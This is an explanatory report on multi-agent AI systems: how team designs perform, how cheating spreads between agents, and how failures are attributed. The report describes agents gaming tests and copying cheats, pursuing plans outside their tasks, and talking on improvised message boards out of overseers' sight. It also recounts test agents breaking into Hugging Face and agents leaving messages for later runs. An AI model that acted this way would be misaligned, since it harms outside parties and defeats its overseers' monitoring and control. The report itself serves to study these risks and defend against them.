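The amplification figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the agents' logs. On average, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, so the 17-fold figure does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks. Differences in amplification also explained little about success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

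The poor result for independent teams is not evidence against voting either. Nothing in that design compared the agents' answers, so having several agents could not help correct errors.

Averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table compares the team designs with a single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
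|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

The financial work divided easily. One agent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third business operations, before the lead agent combined their findings. In the video game Minecraft, making an object often took three short steps: looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. Centralised teams assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although any agent could see both at once, so they used much of their budget on messages about a job one agent could do alone.

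Kim, Gu and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict performance from the task, the AI model and the team design. It identified the best of the five designs in 87% of cases not used to train it, compared with 20% for a random guess and 54% for a method based only on the AI model's ability. This is good evidence that group performance is partly predictable.

Predicting how well a team would do was harder. The statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates, and it predicted absolute success rates poorly for kinds of task that were not in its data. An operator could therefore use it to choose a design for a familiar kind of work, but not to certify that the chosen team would be reliable.

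Adding agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This pattern held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in two of the benchmarks. If it also holds for newer models, teams of agents will lose their advantage on many current tasks as single agents improve, though they may gain one on harder tasks. The study measured success at assigned work, so it does not show which designs are least likely to cause harm.

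### Is a centrally run team just one large agent?

If one operator runs several copies of the same model towards one goal, the team may seem to be a single agent with a complicated internal process. Its risks would then be single-agent risks. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) gives the conditions under which this is true.

They imagine one agent that plays each team member in turn. At every step, it receives the instructions and conversation that the team member would have received. They prove that it produces the same range of conversations, with the same probabilities, as the team does, provided that

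- all the team members run on the same model
- tools always have the same effect when given the same input
- the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible conversation and tool results
- the model always gives the same reply to the same input, or the two systems use the same random numbers.

The proof goes step by step. If both systems have reached the same point, they ask the same model the same question, so they reach the same next point.

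Xu and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of agents, using GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Across 12 comparisons on six benchmarks, the single agent's score ranged from 3.7 percentage points below the team's to 1 point above it. The single agent was usually cheaper because it did not process the same background again for each team member. In one set of question-answering tasks, the estimated cost was $0.53 for the single agent and $1.44 for the team.

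The objection is therefore right about many teams in use today. Where the conditions hold, an operator can test, monitor and stop the team as one system. But the operator has to test the whole team, because a single agent that reproduces the team also reproduces its mistakes.

A single agent stops being equivalent to a team when the team's members have separate contexts. Xu and colleagues' single agent could see the whole conversation, while members of a real team may each see only part of it. Putting everything in one context can help, as it did when one coordinator outperformed separate agents in the clinic. But a reviewer that has already read the first agent's reasoning is more likely to repeat its mistake, so a vote or an independent check needs agents that cannot see one another's work.

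Using a team of agents instead of a single agent can also affect safety. In Shen and colleagues' consulting experiment, a single agent that played every role behaved more ethically than the team.

The proof also doesn't cover teams that mix models. In a small trial by Xu and colleagues, a team that combined GPT-4o mini with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku generally did no better than the best team running on just one of them. The trial used an automatically designed team, so a better mixture might have performed better.

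The equivalence matters least when agents have different principals. One agent could act for both the buyer and the seller of a machine, but it would then know both sides' negotiating limits, which neither principal would willingly reveal. Someone would also have to decide whose interests it should favour. One could still describe a market of agents with different principals as a single system, but no operator would have the authority to set its goal, inspect all its records or switch it off.

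## How does bad behaviour spread from one agent to many?

Bad behaviour spreads when agents see it in one another's work and copy it. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake without contact, but copying can spread a rare mistake to agents that would not have made it on their own. Whether the mistake dies out or keeps spreading depends on how many agents see each instance and how likely each is to copy it.

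### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For behaviour that agents copy,

R = number of agents that see the behaviour × chance that each one copies it.

Suppose an agent cheats on a job, four other agents see its work, and each has a 20% chance of copying the cheat. R is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If every new cheat also has four observers, the first case leads to 0.8 more on average, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The expected total is

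1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases.

With eight observers, R is 1.6 and the series has no limit. The tenth round of copying adds about 110 cases on average, and growth stops only when there are no new agents left to copy the cheat or something else changes. Even so, there is a 17% chance that none of the first eight observers copies the cheat, and about 30% of outbreaks with this R eventually die out by luck.

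The agents in the two examples are identical, and only the number that can see each other's work has changed. A test of one isolated agent measures how often the behaviour starts, but it measures neither factor in R because there are no other agents to copy or be copied. If agents cheat unprompted in one job out of 10,000, a company that runs a million jobs will have about 100 first cases. At R = 0.8, these lead to about 500 cases in all. At R = 1.6, a single first case could spread to most of the company's agents.

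The formula uses a fixed chance of copying, but agents may be more likely to copy something that many others already do. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents that behave well alone can adopt a bad position as a group once enough members hold it, and can keep it after the agents that started it have left. A behaviour that dies out when one agent tries it may therefore spread if twenty start at once.

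### Cheating among coding agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how often agents copy a cheat, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions before running it. Every agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed agents not to write code to get around a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that made the faulty test pass anyway were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

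Most of the agents ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of one another's code and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats in view | One cheat | Three cheats |
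|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For all three models, the first cheat made far more difference than the next two. The 44% in the top row is well above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated with that sentence in their instructions, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. A careless instruction can therefore lead one agent to cheat, and others then copy it.

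How far a cheat spreads also depends on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials, so its R for this cheat would be close to zero. That may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid mentions another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. Vaid had an AI reviewer check the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Agents may treat approval as permission, or they may copy the cheat because the record shows them a method that passes the test, and there is evidence for both. When Vaid added a note to the record saying that a later audit had withdrawn the approval, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from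 96% to 68%. Approval therefore made copying more likely, but most agents still cheated after it was withdrawn.

If the visible method is part of the problem, operators should reject a cheat and also remove it from the record. Vaid did not test this, but *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports a similar intervention, in which deleting the messages responsible for a violation reduced violations from 93% to 6% in one set of conversations and from 98% to 9% in another. Deleting a single message often failed because other messages carried the same content.

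Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label yet, while 82% copied one that the record already showed as accepted.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Agents cheated on 70% of new problems after seeing an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% when they started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39%, so starting with a new agent removed most of the effect.

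Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large organisation. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were honest. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

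Not all of this came from the planted cheat. Only six agents in a network, about 3% of those free to choose, could see it at first, so most of the 11% must have had another reason. Seeing honest neighbours fail may have been enough. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty. Cheating did not spread in the same networks on their second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule even though each network still had its planted cheater.

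Vaid changed only what agents saw, so the experiments show that seeing a cheat causes agents to cheat. They do not show how often this happens in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

### Ideas that ask to be passed on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that spread was easy to prevent. The study looked at ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, such as a devotion to whales or a belief that AI should dominate people. The researchers used an automated search to find versions that spread well, then planted them in one agent. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project. In another, agents met in pairs and kept no memory of the conversation except what they had saved to a file.

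If an agent passes an idea on with probability *p*, R exceeds 1 and the idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. In the paired meetings, some of the messages also told agents to do something, such as save an advert for a cryptocurrency. Agents that had added such a message to their standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so it would tend to spread if each agent met two others. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on 17% of the time, so each would need to meet about six others for it to spread.

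Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions nearly stopped the spread. The warning still worked when the researchers searched for new messages to defeat it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded others to delete the idea. Harmful ideas also spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the messages completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

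Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts to spread such ideas, none very successful, and concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

The two studies are compatible if some kinds of behaviour spread more easily than others. A message that urges an agent to copy it looks suspicious and distracts the agent from its job. Vaid's cheat, by contrast, was ordinary code in a file the agents had good reason to read, and it solved a problem they were stuck on. The agents' instructions already prohibited cheating, but this general rule did not protect them as Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning did. Another reason for caution, Anderson suggests, is that the ideas most likely to catch on among real agents may be hard to reproduce in an experiment.

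### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents. The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant them to work in isolation. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a practice program. Many tasks were impossible because the flaw did not give the agent the access it needed. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Some noticed that they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and on 8 July they began using it as a message board.

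Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that 53 agents were posting on the main board three hours after its first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse most of the records.

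A message board greatly increases the first factor in R. Each agent in Vaid's networks had six neighbours, but a post on a shared board may have hundreds of readers. With 500 readers, R reaches 1 even if each has only a 0.2% chance of copying the post.

### Why the agents joined

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the secret codes that proved a task was complete. They did not simply submit them, because they believed a scorer would read their records and reject any code obtained improperly. OpenAI's test included no such check, so the codes would have earned full marks. The mistaken belief became common on the board and gave agents with different tasks the shared goal of finding out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They hoped Hugging Face held useful information.

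The investigators used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
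| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These classifications suggest that most agents joined because they thought the attack would be useful, and fewer because another agent asked them to. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

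Restraint could also pass between agents. One agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to data. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But the agents treated the board as the authority to consult, rather than the people running the test.

### What the group could do that its members could not

The board let agents learn from experiments that no single agent had a reason to run. An agent normally cannot find out what happens after it submits its work, because its run ends then. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by arranging for information about the scoring process to reach the board after they had finished, which helped only the other agents. Others tried experiments that ended their runs early, sometimes under pressure from agents that would benefit.

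The group also kept knowledge that would otherwise have disappeared. The agent that started the main board was running short of its computing budget when a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second used them to organise hundreds of others. While the second agent was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to it.

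Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. But by 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. They wasted much of their effort by duplicating work and overwriting one another's files, and they sometimes allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

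### The signals that OpenAI missed

Agents had been leaving each other messages for two months before the attack. OpenAI's account shows that staff saw part of what was happening on several occasions.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posted the first known request for help from other agents | No known response |
| About 26 May | Agents used the board and reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw both kinds of activity |
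| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the package service and probed the network | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy activity made the package service fail | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt the service and removed the old board |
| 7–8 July | Agents created new message boards | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
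| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security alert led staff to begin stopping the tests |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were involved.

The staff who rebuilt the service treated the problem mainly as a security flaw. According to OpenAI, the incident-response leaders did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. Repairing the service removed the old messages but did not change the agents' tendency to look for one another. In a later review, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, which helps explain why a new board appeared about a day after the tests resumed.

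OpenAI now has AI systems that monitor its agents' written reasoning, and says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company made that judgement after it knew what to look for. A warning also does not help if the people who receive it let the test continue, as happened after the June alert.

### How far the case applies elsewhere

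The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI reported that, in early experiments it designed after the incident, its normal product software and instructions could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. Both models ran with reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary products would behave like this, but it shows that a released model can take part in such an attack.

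The impossible tasks were included by mistake. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its practice programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets may also be more likely to take part. But faulty tasks are common enough in real work. For example, an employee may ask an agent for a file that no longer exists.

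### Did the group change its members?

The 93% figure supports Anderson's suggestion that the board may have attracted agents that were already misbehaving. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents might have attacked Hugging Face without encouragement if they had known how.

The group also appears to have influenced individual agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before and during the attack joined in. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and then it rose within hours. Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason for joining. OpenAI had also trained the models to collaborate in other settings, so they may have treated requests from the board as instructions.

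The sudden rise could have happened because agents copied one another, or because each decided separately that a newly discovered method was worth using. To tell these apart, researchers would need to give similar agents the same impossible tasks and let only a random half of them see the board. Nobody did this during the incident. Vaid's experiments made that kind of comparison and found a large effect, but for a much less serious offence than attacking another company.

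How to prevent a repeat depends on the answer. If the board mainly attracted cheats, removing impossible tasks and training agents to admit failure would remove most of the risk. If it turned honest agents into attackers, developers would also need to limit what agents can read from one another. Either way, the board gave its members knowledge and tools that most of them would not have had alone.

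### Contact between separate test runs

Later that month, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also made contact without anyone planning it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026, researchers ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

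One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and material it had left behind, and agents in later runs found and used them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are weak evidence of how often such contact would occur. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a human reviewer rejected malicious code the agent had submitted to a public project.

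The agents could influence one another without running at the same time, because the messages stayed available on a public website after the run that produced them had ended. Starting each test with a fresh agent does not prevent this kind of spread if the new agent can find what an earlier one left behind.

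## When a group of agents fails, how can the cause be found?

Investigators with good records can usually work out what each agent did, but showing which action caused a failure is much harder. In recent tests, the best AI models identified the right agent in 67% to 82% of failures, but the right step in only 39% to 52%. Some failures also have no single cause.

People who ask what caused a failure may be asking any of three questions. Suppose a company's agents pay a forged invoice. An investigator may want to know which event led to the payment, such as an agent copying a false account number from an email. A developer will want to know which agent or design choice was at fault. Perhaps the agent copied the number correctly, but nobody had assigned an agent to check it. The company will also ask who should be held responsible for the loss, which depends on law and contracts as well as the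 facts.

### When two errors combine

An agent's error usually counts as a cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened had the agent acted correctly. This counterfactual test works well when there is one error, but with two, the result depends on how they combine.

Suppose a team of agents arranges a business trip. The flight agent books the wrong day and the hotel agent books a room in the wrong city. Either mistake alone would ruin the trip. In another team, one agent prepares a payment for a forged invoice and a second agent approves it. The company loses money only if both agents make a mistake.

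| Errors corrected | Business trip | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Company loses the money |
| Only the first agent's | Fails | Company keeps the money |
| Only the second agent's | Fails | Company keeps the money |
| Both | Succeeds | Company keeps the money |

Correcting only the flight or only the hotel does not save the trip, so neither agent caused the failure by the counterfactual test, although both made serious mistakes. For the invoice, correcting either mistake saves the money, so both agents count as causes.

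The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the result of joint work, and researchers now use it to divide responsibility for failures. They start with no errors and add the agents' errors one at a time. An agent's share of the responsibility, called its Shapley value, is the change in the result when its error is added, averaged over every possible order.

In the trip example, the first error added causes the whole failure, and the second adds nothing. Each agent's error comes first in half of the possible orders, so each agent's share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. In the invoice example, the first error does no harm by itself, and adding the second causes the whole loss. Each agent's share is again ½, calculated as ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.

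An equal split seems fair in both cases, but a developer who saw only the shares could not tell how many corrections were needed. The trip needed two corrections, while either correction alone would have stopped the payment.

Calculating exact Shapley values also requires many tests. With 20 agents, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of errors to test. Testing them one after another, at one minute each, would take about two years, and agents that behave differently from run to run would need several tests per combination. Sampling some of the orders at random requires far fewer tests but gives only an estimate.

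*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach, which is to look for the smallest sets of corrections that would make the run succeed. The method replaces suspect messages with correct ones, first singly and then in pairs, and reruns the work that followed. For the trip, it would return one set containing both the flight and the hotel. For the invoice, it would return two separate sets, either of which would be enough.

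In 90 simulated cases, the method found every such set with an average of 25 reruns. Trying every message and every pair took 56, and computing exact Shapley values took 3,285. But the researchers already had the correct messages and knew which messages had influenced which others. When they hid 10% of those links, the method found the complete answer only about 55% of the time.

Another option is to redefine the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most, as *DCFA* (2026) does for runs that no single correction rescues. This helps if failure comes in degrees, such as when a traveller would rather lose the hotel than the flight. If the trip can only succeed or fail, correcting either error alone doesn't reduce the failure, so the definition can't identify the decisive error.

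There may be no error to correct. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions in which every component works as designed. For example, the two Amazon sellers' programs both followed their rules exactly as they raised prices to $23 million.

### Paying a team by its joint result

If nobody can tell who did what, it is also hard to give each member of a team a reason to be careful. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Bengt Holmström, 1982) analysed this problem for human workers whose employer sees only what they produce together.

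Suppose two firms' agents jointly prepare a report, and the firms split the fee equally. An extra round of checking by either firm would cost it $60 and raise the fee by $100, so together the firms would gain $40. But the firm that pays for the check receives only half of the extra fee, so it loses $10 and has no reason to check. If ten firms split the fee equally, the firm that pays would receive only $10 of the extra fee and lose $50.

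Dividing the fee unequally doesn't solve the problem. For every firm to make all the worthwhile checks, each would need to receive the full $100 that its check adds, but the shares can't add up to more than the fee. Holmström proved that, under fairly general assumptions, no rule that always divides the whole output among the team leads every member to make the level of effort that is best for the team.

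His solution is to let some of the money leave the team. If the client pays nothing unless the report reaches the standard that full effort would produce, a firm that skips its check loses its entire share. The client doesn't need to know which firm was careless. But it does need to know what standard to expect, and careful firms can still lose their fee through bad luck.

The theorem applies most directly to the firms behind the agents. A developer training a team of agents is less constrained, because training rewards are numbers that need not add up to a fixed sum, so the developer can give every agent the team's full score. But in a large team, that score depends mostly on what the other agents did, so each agent learns little from it about its own mistakes.

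### Finding the decisive step in a log

Most research on finding the cause of a failure in agent teams gives a language model the log of a failed run and asks it where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each failure.

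An error is decisive if replacing that one action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is considered the decisive one. In the invoice case, the decisive error was made by the agent that prepared the payment. The trip has no decisive error, because no single correction would have made it succeed.

The best method in the original study identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Finding the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps, and a method that picks the wrong step may still pick one taken by the right agent.

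Part of the problem was that the logs contained only what the agents wrote, not the instructions and messages they received. If an agent reports the wrong population for a city, for example, the mistake may be its own, or another agent may have given it the wrong figure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the Who&When failures.

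A benchmark published in April 2026 contains complete records of 220 failures, including each agent's inputs and tool use and the design of the system. A judge that could search these records identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the information about the system, it identified the right step only 17% of the time.

Those judges also had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, their step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. In practice, an investigator may know that a team's answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

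Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently from Zhang and colleagues. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they count the decisive step as the point where that agent misses it. For the forged invoice, they would name the agent that approved the payment instead of the one that prepared it. Both definitions are reasonable, but a developer would repair a different agent under each.

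Models have improved since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested newer ones on Who&When in October 2026 (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Who&When's short logs average 9 steps and its long ones average 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
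| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |

The differences between these models mean little, because the percentages imply that there were only 28 long logs, so one log changes a score by 3.6 points. The improvement over the 2025 results is much larger. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that, on another set of failures, the newest models it tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, still missed the decisive step about half the time.

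Models may also contain more information about a failure than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model as it processed the short logs. The classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of asking the model directly. But the classifier was trained on marked logs, so some of the gap may come from learning where in a log the marked step tends to be, rather than from information about the failure.

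### Is there one right answer?

A low score is hard to interpret if experts disagree about the correct answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the steps that led to failure in 289 logs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think that an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, while another might consider it acceptable to start with the code.

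When In and colleagues asked models the same question several times, the models gave a range of answers that matched different experts' views. The researchers conclude that models scored poorly on earlier benchmarks largely because those benchmarks accepted only one answer. A developer may therefore find a single verdict less useful than a ranked list of suspect steps that starts with the ones every expert marked.

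Scores can also overstate how well a method finds the cause of a failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined failures by single agents doing customer-service work. A rule that always named the last step, without using the log's contents, was right 67% to 96% of the time.

Always naming the last step did so well because most of these agents gave up before finishing. No action ruins the task in these cases, so the benchmark marks the point where the agent stopped, which is necessarily near the end. Only 66 of the 596 failures contained a step that made success impossible, and on those the rule did little better than guessing.

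A judge's accuracy therefore means little without a comparison to a simple rule of this kind, and 67% accuracy on one benchmark may be a worse result than 30% on another. Several published methods still clearly beat such rules on other sets of failures, so they do get some useful information from the logs.

### What replay adds

A log can show that an error came before a failure, but not whether the failure would have happened without the error. An investigator can test this directly through replay, by restoring the system to its state just before a suspect step, changing that step and letting the agents continue.

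Chen and colleagues found that replay raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Replay may be more useful for checking a diagnosis without relying on an expert's opinion. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave 13 models the records of 62 failures by single agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. Each model had to choose one step and supply a better action. The original agent then continued from that point in five separate runs.

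An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. Canale and Soulis therefore ran a placebo five times, in which the agent repeated its original action and continued from there. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

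A repair can succeed without undoing the original cause. For example, if an agent uses an outdated refund policy, a later action that brings up the current policy may rescue the task. Explaining a failure afterwards is also a different skill from preventing one. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of five at intervening during a run.

Replay also requires an accurate copy of the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. They restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

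The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The experiment shows that copies can agree with each other and still differ from the original run, so investigators should compare them with that run as well. It does not show that such differences lead to wrong diagnoses, because the researchers used a fixed program in place of a language model and the final grades never changed.

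An investigator can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* produced 12,326 such failures by replaying successful runs up to some point and then inserting an error. *AgenTracer* used a similar method to train a small model that beat much larger 2025 models on Who&When. However, failures with one planted error may be easier to explain than natural failures, in which several errors can combine.

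In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the environment. An operator can often save the states of its own agents too, but it cannot restore another firm's agents, undo a payment, or make a customer forget an email. In an open network, investigators will usually have to reason from incomplete records.

### Faults in the design

The decisive step may be only a symptom. If an agent approves a forged invoice because nobody told it to check account numbers, correcting that one approval will not prevent the next mistake.

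*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked for recurring faults of this kind. Expert annotators closely analysed 150 records of agent teams at work and derived categories from what they saw, instead of starting with a fixed list. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. The researchers then used a language model to apply it to more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks.

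| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
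| Checking the work | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

MAST gives developers a common vocabulary and shows them where to look, but labeling a failure does not prove what caused it. Cemri and colleagues found that checking failures were common even in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes a separate set of records in which incorrect checking appeared in 94% of one model's failed runs and 50% of its successful ones. Incorrect checking is strongly linked with failure, but harder tasks could make both more likely.

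Changing the design and measuring the result gives better evidence. Cemri and colleagues report gains of 9.4% and 15.6% from two such changes. This method shows developers what to change, which is usually what they care about most, but it doesn't explain any particular failure.

MAST also reflects the systems it was derived from, whose agents belonged to one team and shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of MAST's failure modes, including losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same form when agents work for different principals and keep separate records. Other failures appear instead, such as an agent never discovering that another organisation's agent has the ability it needs.

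### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows how hard attribution can be even with unusually good access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

With both sets of records, the investigators could trace ideas from one agent to another. They could see which agent posted a stolen password, which agents read it and what they did next. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts were missing small parts, though, so they covered only a little over 90% of that activity.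 The agents had also sometimes communicated outside the board.

Even the order of events was uncertain. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for its individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened. Without recorded times, it is much harder to tell whether one agent copied another or had the same idea independently.

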